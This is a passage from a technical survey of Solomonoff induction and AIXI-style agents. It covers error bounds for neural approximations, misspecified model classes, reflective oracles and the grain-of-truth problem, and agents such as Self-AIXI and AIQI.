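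Their machine used a programming language with only seven instructions. Few random programs in it do anything interesting, but changing the sampling probabilities made interesting programs 137 times as common. They proved that, under mild conditions, the prior remains universal after such a change.

They trained five kinds of network in three sizes, each on 64 million sequences. The most informative test used bits from randomly drawn context trees instead of the universal machine, since context-tree weighting computes the exact mixture for these trees. On sequences of 256 bits, the largest transformer's predictions were practically indistinguishable from the exact ones, and the largest LSTM did almost as well. This shows that ordinary training can find a very good substitute for the exact update, though it doesn't show how the networks arrive at their predictions.

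The match did not extend to longer sequences, although the exact mixture works at any length. On 1,024 bits, four times the training length, the transformers failed and the LSTMs did best.

The random programs had no exact answer to compare with, so Grau-Moya and colleagues calculated a loose upper limit on the ideal predictor's loss from the programs that had generated the data, after removing useless instructions. All the networks had losses below this limit, and larger ones did better. Transformers trained only on program output also did somewhat better than random guessing on 15 algorithmic tasks such as arithmetic and reversing strings. Grau-Moya and colleagues acknowledge that these results cannot guarantee that the networks are universal. Their convergence argument assumes that the network can represent the mixture and that training finds the right parameters, which they call unrealistic.

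*Compression via Pre-trained Transformers* (Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) later used real data, training transformers on 165 gigabytes of raw text, images or audio, and on combinations of these. Low log loss means good compression, and even small models could compress several types of data well. But they generally did poorly on types missing from their training data. This is unsurprising, since minimizing log loss trains a network to match the mixture behind its own training data, and that mixture need not be universal.

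### Almost right on average

No real network reaches the minimum loss. Suppose its expected log loss exceeds the minimum by at most η bits, added up over the whole sequence. For the exact mixture, the total squared error in an environment of prior weight w is at most ln(1/w). Li and Teng prove that the network's error is at most about

1.1 · (log₂(1/w) + η/w)

The new term grows with 1/w rather than with its logarithm. For example, if η is 0.01 and the environment's shortest program is K = 20 bits long, then w is about 2⁻²⁰ and the exact mixture's error is at most 13.9. For the network, η/w is about 10,500, which raises the limit on its error to about 11,500.

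The bound is tight up to a constant factor. To show this, Li and Teng take a deterministic environment that begins with a string to which the mixture assigns a very low probability, say q = 2⁻²⁰. They build a predictor that copies the mixture everywhere except after this string, where it treats the next N bits as coin tosses. Each altered prediction adds at most one bit of loss, but only about one training sequence in a million begins with the string, so the expected loss rises by at most q · N. The predictor can therefore alter 10,485 predictions while raising the expected loss by at most 0.01 bits. In the environment that always begins with the string, it makes all of these altered predictions, and each adds 1/2 to the squared error, for a total of about 5,240.

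This *rare-prefix construction* works for infinitely many environments under the universal prior. In Li and Teng's examples, the environment prints m ones, a zero, m bits with no short description, and then zeros forever. The predictor fails to predict the endless zeros, a very simple pattern, but this mistake barely increases the training loss. The total error can become large only over long sequences, because the squared error of a single prediction is at most 2. Over 256 symbols, the total cannot exceed 512.

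The penalty nearly disappears when averaged over environments according to the prior. Li and Teng prove that the network's average error equals the mixture's average error plus the expected squared distance between their predictions. That distance is at most η · ln 2, or about 0.007 here. The environment in the example has an extra error of about 5,240 but a prior weight of one in a million, so it adds about 0.005 to the average. A network can therefore score well on a broad benchmark and still fail completely on a rare task.

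Between these extremes, the penalty depends on how much more common a task is in use than in training. If no environment is more than C times as common, the average extra error, compared with the ideal predictor for the new mix of environments, is at most

ln 2 · (√(log₂ C) + √(C · η))²

For a family of tasks that makes up 1 per cent of the training data, C is 100 and the limit is about 8.9 when η is 0.01. Raising the family's share to 10 per cent lowers the limit to about 3.2, if the network still comes within 0.01 bits of the new minimum. This supports the common practice of adding data on important but rare tasks.

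The choice of universal machine also matters more for an approximation than for the exact mixture. A 10-bit translator between two machines adds at most about 7 to the exact mixture's error limit. If a network is trained on one machine's prior and tested on the other's, the limit also contains a term of order 4¹⁰ · η, which is about 10,000 for η = 0.01.

One remedy, considered by Li and Teng, is to train the network to minimise the average squared log loss of whole sequences, which penalises rare, very large losses more heavily. The term η/w then becomes √(η/w), but another term appears that grows with the logarithm of the sequence length. With the same numbers, the first term falls from 10,500 to about 100, although η now measures the excess squared loss, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

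For the full universal mixture, a neural network cannot achieve even a fixed η over an unlimited time. Suwandi adapts Putnam's diagonal argument to show that any computable predictor's divergence from the mixture grows at least in proportion to the length of the sequence. Secure cryptography would further limit any efficient predictor, including an efficient network.

### When the agent chooses where to test its model

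The problem is worse when the agent chooses actions, because its planner determines which of the network's predictions matter. The network may have learned from episodes in which one policy, β, chose the actions, while the agent now follows another policy, π. Suwandi measures this mismatch with a *coverage coefficient* κ. Each combination of a history and a next action has one probability under π and another under β, both calculated in the mixture, and κ is the largest ratio of the first to the second. If β took an action in one episode out of 100 and π always takes it, κ is at least 100.

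A divergence of η bits in training can grow to at most κ · η under the new policy. In a particular environment, rarity can increase the error by another factor of 1/w, to order κ · η/w. Suwandi proves that, under one universal prior, the error can reach this order in infinitely many computable environments. With κ = 100, the penalty of about 10,000 in the earlier example becomes about a million.

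A smaller case shows how a rare environment and a rare action combine. Suppose an environment has a weight of 1/100 and can be identified from its first percept. The training policy then takes the risky action in one episode out of 100, so this environment and this action occur together only once in 10,000 episodes. After the risky action, the next percept is a fair coin toss, but the network gives heads a probability of 3/4. This mistake raises the expected training loss by only 0.00002 bits. For an agent that is in this environment and always takes the risky action, the prediction has a squared error of 0.125 every time.

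The environment's rarity matters only once the history distinguishes it from the other candidates. At each point, the relevant ratio is the policy ratio multiplied by the factor by which the environment's weight has grown since the start. If the history fits all the candidates equally well, that factor is 1. Every environment has then supplied training data for this point, so only the action's rarity matters.

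An agent ultimately needs accurate values. For a total reward between 0 and 1 per episode, Suwandi proves that the network's estimate of a policy's value differs from the mixture's by at most

δ + √(c · η · ln 2 / 2)

Here c can be any number that is at least 1, and δ is the probability that the policy leads to a point more than c times as likely under π as under β. With η = 0.001, c = 20 and δ = 0.02, the bound is about 0.10. If it holds for both the policy the agent chooses and the best policy, the agent loses at most about 0.21 by planning with the network. The bound remains useful when κ is infinite, which happens whenever the agent might do something that never occurred in training. But neither term can be dropped, and halving the second one requires reducing the training error to a quarter of its value.

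Planning also tends to favour action sequences whose rewards the network overestimates. In another of Suwandi's examples, an agent chooses 20 actions in a row, each 0 or 1. Every sequence has an expected reward of 1/2 except twenty zeros, which has an expected reward of 1/4, but the network predicts 3/4 for it. Random behaviour in training produces this sequence about once in a million episodes, so the error adds less than a millionth of a bit to the expected loss. A planner that compares the predicted rewards of all the sequences still picks this one.

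Such errors also affect safety mechanisms that depend on value estimates. The Golden Handcuffs agent calls a mentor when its estimated value falls to −1. To ensure that an approximate version defers to the mentor whenever the ideal agent would, Suwandi raises the threshold by (L + 1) · b, where L is the largest penalty and b is the limit on the value error as a fraction of the reward range. With L = 1,999 and b = 0.001, the threshold rises from −1 to 1, the highest possible value, so the agent would always defer. The large penalties that make the ideal agent cautious therefore require extremely accurate predictions from an approximate version.

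### Do large language models approximate Solomonoff induction?

Large language models train on log loss over vast amounts of text and adapt to new tasks within their context. Nathan Young and Michael Witbrock explored the comparison with Solomonoff induction in *Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction* (2024). Grau-Moya and colleagues suggested that in-context learning might be a sign that these models roughly approximate it. They added that text written by people suits human tasks better than the output of random programs does. Genewein and colleagues see training on internet-scale data as a resource-bounded approximation of universal compression that improves with scale, but they say the theoretical arguments for pursuing superintelligence this way are neither complete nor conclusive.

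The results on log loss support only the claim that a perfectly trained model would reproduce the mixture of sources behind its training text. That mixture is the universal one only if the sources follow the universal prior, which minimizing log loss does not ensure. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) make this objection in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*. They also examine the strongest version of the opposing claim, Jun Wan and Lingrui Mei's argument that next-token prediction approximately implements Solomonoff induction. They point out that Wan and Mei's later formulation assumes that the prior it constructs is already close to Solomonoff's.

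Zenil and colleagues also tested 26 language models with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters on digit sequences from a fixed class of small programs. They compared each model with the Krichevsky-Trofimov counting rule. By dominance, a mixture that gives this rule a weight of 0.10 can trail it by at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. After 24 symbols, the best model trailed by 4.5 bits, the median model by 36.5 and the worst by 128.

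This rules out a mixture with that much weight on the rule, but a universal mixture could give the rule less weight. Over 256 symbols, three models settled at 7 to 13 bits behind, which would fit a weight between about 1/100 and 1/8,000. Others kept falling further behind, which a mixture containing the rule cannot do forever. The models also gave some probability to continuations that the programs never produce. That may partly reflect their training on ordinary text, where a string of digits usually ends. Zenil and colleagues do not extend their conclusion to newer systems such as Fable and Astra, which they no longer regard as purely statistical language models.

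Sterkenburg doubts that the claim is informative, even if it is true. Any computable predictor can count as an approximation of Solomonoff's, given a suitably constructed universal machine and suitable limits on its running time and program length. He raises the same doubt about a finding by Chris Mingard and colleagues that networks with random parameters favour functions that a standard compression method can describe briefly. He considers this bias interesting but specific to one compression method.

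The claim would be more informative if someone specified the mixture and showed that a model comes within a small η of it. Nobody has done this for a deployed language model. A measured loss combines the entropy of the source with the model's excess loss, and the two can't be separated using the total alone. Suwandi notes that neither a low training loss nor a good score on unrelated text is enough to establish the assumption. The assumption is also demanding because η covers the whole sequence. An excess of 0.01 bits per token (a short piece of text) adds up to 1,000 bits over 100,000 tokens.

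## What happens when the true environment is not among the candidates?

If the true environment is outside the model class, a Bayesian agent can become almost certain of a false candidate and make the same mistake forever. In the long run it predicts about as well as its best candidate, but that candidate may be poor. AIXI can have this problem too, because its model class, though enormous, leaves out any world that contains another AIXI. Researchers have constructed classes that include such worlds, but only for agents with unlimited computing power.

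### A confident mistake

In the two-lever example, suppose the agent considers only environments A and B, with equal weights. In A, the left lever gives a reward with probability 0.8 and the right with probability 0.2. B reverses these numbers. The true probabilities are 0.6 for the left lever and 0.7 for the right.

Each success on the left multiplies the odds of A against B by 4, and each failure divides them by 4. If the agent pulls left 100 times and succeeds 60 times, the odds in favour of A are 4²⁰, or about a trillion to one. The agent now expects 0.8 per pull from the left lever but gets 0.6. It also expects 0.2 per pull from the right lever, which actually yields 0.7.

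If the agent had pulled the right lever 100 times, it would have become just as certain of B. Under its model both levers are equally informative, so it always pulls the one that currently looks better. If it breaks ties in favour of left, it settles permanently on the left lever with probability 7/15 and then loses 0.1 per pull.

When the true environment is in the class, the agent at least learns the value of its own policy. Here it overestimates that value by 0.2 forever, and it grows more certain of this estimate as it sees more data.

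### Closeness to the best candidate

After many independent pulls of one lever, the posterior concentrates on the candidate with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. For the left lever, the divergence is 0.105 nats per pull for A and 0.382 for B, so the log odds of A over B grow by an average of 0.277 per pull. For the right lever, B is closer, with a divergence of 0.028 compared with 0.583 for A. Which candidate is closest therefore depends on which lever the agent pulls.

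If two candidates are equally close to the true environment, the posterior may never settle. Suppose left paid exactly half the time and the agent pulled only that lever. After 100 pulls, the numbers of successes and failures typically differ by about ten, which is enough to favor one candidate by a million to one. The agent would swing forever between being almost sure of A and almost sure of B.

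The error bound from the belief update survives in a weaker form. Dominance holds for every candidate ν, true or false, so taking logarithms and averaging under the true environment μ yields

Dₙ(μ, ξ) ≤ ln(1/w(ν)) + Dₙ(μ, ν)

where Dₙ is the KL divergence over n steps. The last term was zero when ν was the truth. In the lever example, the bound after 1,000 pulls of the left lever is 0.7 + 105 nats, and it keeps growing. All it guarantees is that, for the actions taken, the average error per pull is eventually about as small as A's.

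A larger class of candidates would help. An agent that counts successes separately for each lever can represent any pair of fixed probabilities, including 0.6 and 0.7. But its class would again exclude the true environment if the probabilities drifted, and a designer who keeps enlarging the class to cover such cases ends up with one like AIXI's.

### Why AIXI's class leaves out AIXI

AIXI's class of environments contains the universal mixture but not AIXI's own policy, because no program can approximate the policy's action probabilities from below. If two AIXI agents play a game, each is part of the other's environment, so each agent's true environment is outside its class. The merging theorem then does not apply, and neither agent is guaranteed to learn to predict the other.

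The difficulty does not depend on computability. Suppose two players repeatedly show a coin, one trying to match the other's side and the other trying to differ. Each believes that its opponent either always shows heads or always shows tails. In the second round, the matching player therefore shows the side it saw in the first, and the other player shows the opposite of the side it saw. Exactly one of them changes sides, whatever they showed first, and this refutes both candidates of the player who did not change.

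Adding "copy the last coin" and "oppose the last coin" to the candidates does not solve the problem, because players who consider these policies have new best responses, which may also be missing from the candidates. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes this loop and concludes that the candidate class must be a fixed point, meaning that it already contains the optimal agents defined over it.

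Finding such a class is the *grain-of-truth problem*. The economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1993 that if Bayesian players in a repeated game each give positive weight to what the others actually do, their play approaches an ε-Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than ε by changing its policy alone. For a long time, researchers could satisfy the positive-weight condition only for small classes.

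### Oracles that answer questions about themselves

An *oracle* is a hypothetical device that answers questions no program can answer. Adding machines with an ordinary oracle to the class does not solve the problem, because an agent that plans over them generally needs a stronger oracle, and a world containing that agent is again outside the class.

Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano found a way around this in 2015 with the *reflective oracle*, which answers questions about machines that use the same oracle. Each question is whether a given machine, run on a given input, outputs 1 with probability above some number p. The oracle answers yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below. If it is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

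The random answers prevent a paradox. Consider a machine that queries the oracle on whether its own output will be 1 with probability above 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Any fixed answer would be wrong, because the machine would always output 0 after a yes and 1 after a no. The only consistent oracle answers yes or no with equal probability, which makes the machine's probability of outputting 1 exactly 1/2.

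If a machine outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise runs forever, the oracle assigns output 1 a fixed probability between 0.3 and 0.5. This turns every semimeasure into a full probability distribution. An agent can then find any probability to within a thousandth by halving the interval from 0 to 1 about ten times.

The oracle also removes the problem of ties, which makes exact AIXI so hard to compute. To choose between two levers, the agent considers a machine that outputs 1 with probability

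(1 + value of left − value of right) / 2

and asks whether this exceeds 1/2. The answer is yes if left is better and no if right is better. If the levers are equally good, a random answer does no harm, and the agent never has to find out that there was a tie.

In 2016, Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein used reflective oracles to solve the grain-of-truth problem. Their class contains every environment that a machine with a fixed reflective oracle can simulate. It includes all computable environments and those that contain *reflective AIXI*, the Bayes-optimal agent for a universal prior over this same class. They also showed that some reflective oracle is limit computable. Wyeth and Hutter point out that this is a better computability result than anyone has proved for exact AIXI. They consider reflective AIXI underappreciated, but it still assumes unlimited computation, which is a serious limitation.

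### How such agents play

A grain of truth guarantees that the agents learn to predict each other, but whether they play well depends on what else they know. Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor showed in 2025 that Bayes-optimal agents with this class converge in the way Kalai and Lehrer described if they know the rules of a repeated game and are uncertain only about the other players' policies.

If the rules are unknown too, Bayes-optimal agents may never explore enough, as happens with the dogmatic prior. Agents that use Thompson sampling, by contrast, converge to ε-Nash equilibria in any unknown computable multi-agent environment, because Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal. For each agent, the others are part of an environment in its class, so the value it could gain by switching to a better policy shrinks towards zero. Once this gain is below ε for every agent, their policies form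 an ε-Nash equilibrium.

An equilibrium need not be a good outcome. In the *prisoner's dilemma*, each of two players cooperates or defects. Suppose each gets 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 1 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Defecting gives a player a higher reward whatever the other does, so in a single round the only equilibrium is for both to defect, and each gets 0.2.

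### Predicting actions and percepts together

Reflective AIXI still treats its own policy as separate from the environment. The single-program agent from the section on belief updating, which Wyeth and Hutter call *joint AIXI*, predicts both its actions and its percepts with one universal mixture. This agent can fail to learn even that the reward equals its latest action.

The failure is a case of misspecification. Joint AIXI's actions come from a policy outside its class, and because actions now count as evidence, errors about the agent can turn into errors about the environment. Suppose an agent considers two universes with equal weights:

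- In P, the agent pulls left with probability 0.9, and left pays with probability 0.8.
- In Q, the agent pulls left with probability 0.1, and left pays with probability 0.2.

The agent in fact always pulls left, and left pays with probability 0.2. After ten pulls with two successes, the payouts favour Q by 4⁶, or 4,096 to 1. An ordinary Bayesian agent would update only on the payouts and predict correctly. But the ten actions favour P by 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion to 1, so the joint posterior favours P by about 850,000 to 1. The agent therefore predicts a success rate of 0.8, and on average each further pull makes it more confident in P.

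The universal mixture also contains the missing combination, an agent that always pulls left and a lever that yields 0.2, so it would recover in this example. It would not recover on the uncomputable action sequences that Wyeth and Hutter found. Those sequences prove that the joint mixture does not dominate the ordinary one, so the joint mixture lacks the guarantee that dominance gives in every environment of the class.

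They also describe a compromise that splits each joint candidate into a policy and an environment, keeps the environment's prior weight, and then updates on percepts alone. The resulting mixture dominates both the joint mixture and the ordinary one.

### Agents inside their own model

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, which describes joint AIXI as concurrent work, keeps actions as evidence and changes the class of candidates instead. Its agents assign weights to *universes*, each of which generates both the agent's actions and its percepts. With a reflective oracle, the class includes universes that contain these same agents. The merging theorem then applies to the whole history, so an agent's predictions of its own actions become correct, as do its predictions of everything else.

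The paper also introduces an alternative oracle, the *reflective universal inductor*. It answers questions about the mixture's own predictions, such as whether the next bit is a 1 with probability above p, while the mixture averages over machines that can consult the oracle. The paper proves that a consistent oracle of this kind exists. Unlike a reflective oracle, it does not have to assign some output the probability of machines that never answer. In exchange, all agents must share one prior, and each may ask only a limited number of questions per action. They can therefore plan only approximately and for a limited number of steps, though both limits can loosen over time.

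Counting actions as evidence changes how agents treat copies of themselves. If an embedded agent in the prisoner's dilemma is certain that its opponent runs the same program, it expects a payoff of 0.6 from cooperating and 0.2 from defecting, so it cooperates. If it instead believes that its opponent will match either choice with probability p, cooperating has an expected payoff of 0.6p and defecting 0.2p + (1 − p), so it cooperates when p is above about 0.71.

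Philosophers call this *evidential* decision theory. *Causal* decision theory recommends defecting, because the agent's choice does not cause its copy's choice. The paper favours the evidential rule partly because it allows cooperation and partly because today's predictive models estimate ordinary conditional probabilities. Under this rule, an agent must never become completely certain of its next action, because the consequences of an action with probability zero are undefined.

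The universal prior produces such links by itself. If an agent and its opponent each take 1,000 bits to describe but share most of their code, a program that describes both may take only 1,010 bits. Their joint prior weight is then roughly 2⁹⁹⁰ times what it would be if the agent treated them as independent. The paper proves that links of any strength occur, whichever universal machine defines the prior.

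Embedded agents with a grain of truth approach a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which each agent's policy is the best one given its beliefs. The policy may not actually be the best one, because the agent's beliefs about actions it never takes may still be false.

### Self-AIXI

An agent that can predict its own actions may not need to plan. Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed such an agent, *Self-AIXI*, in 2023. It keeps one mixture over environments and another over policies, which may include its own. For each available action, it estimates the value of taking that action now and then behaving as it predicts it will. It takes the action with the highest estimate, without searching a tree for the best later actions.

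This can still lead to far-sighted behaviour. Each choice improves slightly on the predicted policy, and as the agent learns to predict these improvements, it builds on them.

The process can also get stuck. Suppose every round starts at a fork. Turning left gives a reward of 0.3 and ends the round. Turning right gives no reward and leads to a second fork, where turning right again gives 1 and turning left gives 0. If Self-AIXI predicts that it would turn right at the second fork with probability only 0.1, it values the first right turn at 0.1 and goes left. It never reaches the second fork, so it never corrects the prediction. Planning two steps ahead would solve this, but a longer series of forks could cause the same failure for any fixed number of steps.

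Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI converges to AIXI's behaviour if the policy class contains Self-AIXI's own policy and the agent's estimates remain sensible after actions it would not normally take. Reflective oracles can satisfy the first condition. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* disproves the conjecture that the second holds for all reasonable classes. It uses a dogmatic prior to construct a universal machine and a computable environment in which Self-AIXI never converges to the best response.

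Kim and Lee replace the second assumption with random exploration. If Self-AIXI takes a random action with a small fixed probability, it sometimes reaches the second fork, finds that turning right is better and learns to predict that it will turn right. They prove that this version is asymptotically optimal up to a small error that depends on how often it explores.

### AIQI

Kim and Lee's own agent, AIQI, also drops the environment model. Its candidates are *return-predictors*. Given the history and the next action, each one assigns probabilities to the possible returns over the next H steps, rounded down to one of M levels. At every step, AIQI picks a random action with probability τ. Otherwise, it averages the predictions by posterior weight and takes the action with the highest expected return. Like AIQI-CTW, the context-tree version described earlier, it must wait for each return before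 updating the weights, so it rotates among N separate mixtures, where N is at least H.

By the theorem, for any ε above zero, suitable settings make AIQI's value eventually stay within ε of the best achievable value, with probability one. The same settings bring its value within ε of the Bayes-optimal value in the mixture of the environments considered. Several AIQI agents that satisfy the conditions converge to an ε-Nash equilibrium.

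The proof has three steps. First, the merging theorem implies that the predicted returns approach the true ones, even for actions the agent would not usually take, because it sometimes tries every action. Second, AIQI therefore chooses an action that is nearly the best, assuming it follows its own policy afterwards. Third, if the agent can gain almost nothing by changing any single action over a long stretch, it can gain little by changing all of them. Rewards beyond that stretch are discounted so heavily that they are negligible.

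The required settings are demanding. The table compares their values at γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1 with those Kim and Lee used for AIQI-CTW in the 4 × 4 grid.

| Setting | Theorem | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Steps in each return (H) | 66 | 12 |
| Separate mixtures (N) | 104 | 12 |
| Levels of return (M) | 1,000 | 13 |
| Long-run share of random actions (τ) | 0.001 | 0.01 |

The theorem also gives no useful estimate of how long learning takes. With two actions and these settings, the proof must cover sequences of 39 actions that the agent may take with a probability as low as 10⁻¹²⁹. The experiments with AIQI-CTW are therefore separate evidence, not a test of the theorem. AIQI-CTW started by choosing almost all its actions at random, and the share of random actions fell to its minimum of 1 per cent only after about 46,000 steps.

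Like other agents that never stop exploring, AIQI also risks trying a fatal action. If one of two actions is fatal and τ is 0.001, its chance of surviving 10,000 steps is below 1 per cent.

AIQI needs a stronger grain-of-truth assumption than AIXI. AIXI's class must contain the true environment, while each of AIQI's mixtures must contain the true distribution of the agent's returns. This requirement is circular because the distribution depends on AIQI's policy, which depends on the mixtures. A reflective oracle again resolves this circularity, provided that AIQI can break ties at random, but the context trees in AIQI-CTW are not guaranteed to resolve it.

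Without an environment model, AIQI is worse at learning from someone else's behaviour. In a simple case of Kim and Lee's counterexample, each round has two steps. Pressing button 1 twice gives a reward of 1, pressing it once and then another button gives 0, and starting with any other button gives 0.2. In the records of someone else's behaviour, only one in ten rounds that started with button 1 continued with a second press. Starting with button 1 therefore earned 0.1 on average, so AIQI learns to avoid it. If AIXI's prior lets it learn the reward rule from the same records, it presses button 1 twice.

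### Sets of distributions instead of a single prior

Reflective oracles do not help an agent with limited memory. In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) represent an agent as a finite machine simulated by its environment, like a pattern of cells in Conway's Game of Life. They prove that, however large the agent is, its environment is partially observable and has infinitely many states. They conclude that the agent should keep adapting instead of converging to a fixed solution. In their tests, deep nonlinear networks struggled to keep adapting, while deep linear networks did better the larger they were.

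Another response is to make the candidates less specific. A candidate could be a set of distributions, such as "left pays with a probability between 0.5 and 0.7 on every pull, and right with a probability between 0.6 and 0.8". The true environment only has to fit this description, so the probabilities may drift within these ranges or depend on an opponent that no program can simulate. The agent then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward over the set. Here it pulls right, which guarantees a payoff probability of at least 0.6, whereas the agent that considered only A and B often settled on left.

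Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed this idea into a theory of learning agents called *infra-Bayesianism*. Wyeth and Hutter mention a later version, *infra-Bayesian physicalism*, as a more extreme departure from AIXI than their own. The Choquet values proposed for semimeasures follow the same worst-case rule.

Judging actions by their worst case can make an agent too cautious. Suppose its only candidate is a set of environments in which an untried lever can give any reward between 0 and 1. The worst case for that lever is 0, so the agent prefers a safe lever that gives 0.01 and never tries the other. A designer can avoid this by adding narrower sets with higher worst-case rewards, but must then choose a prior weight for each set.
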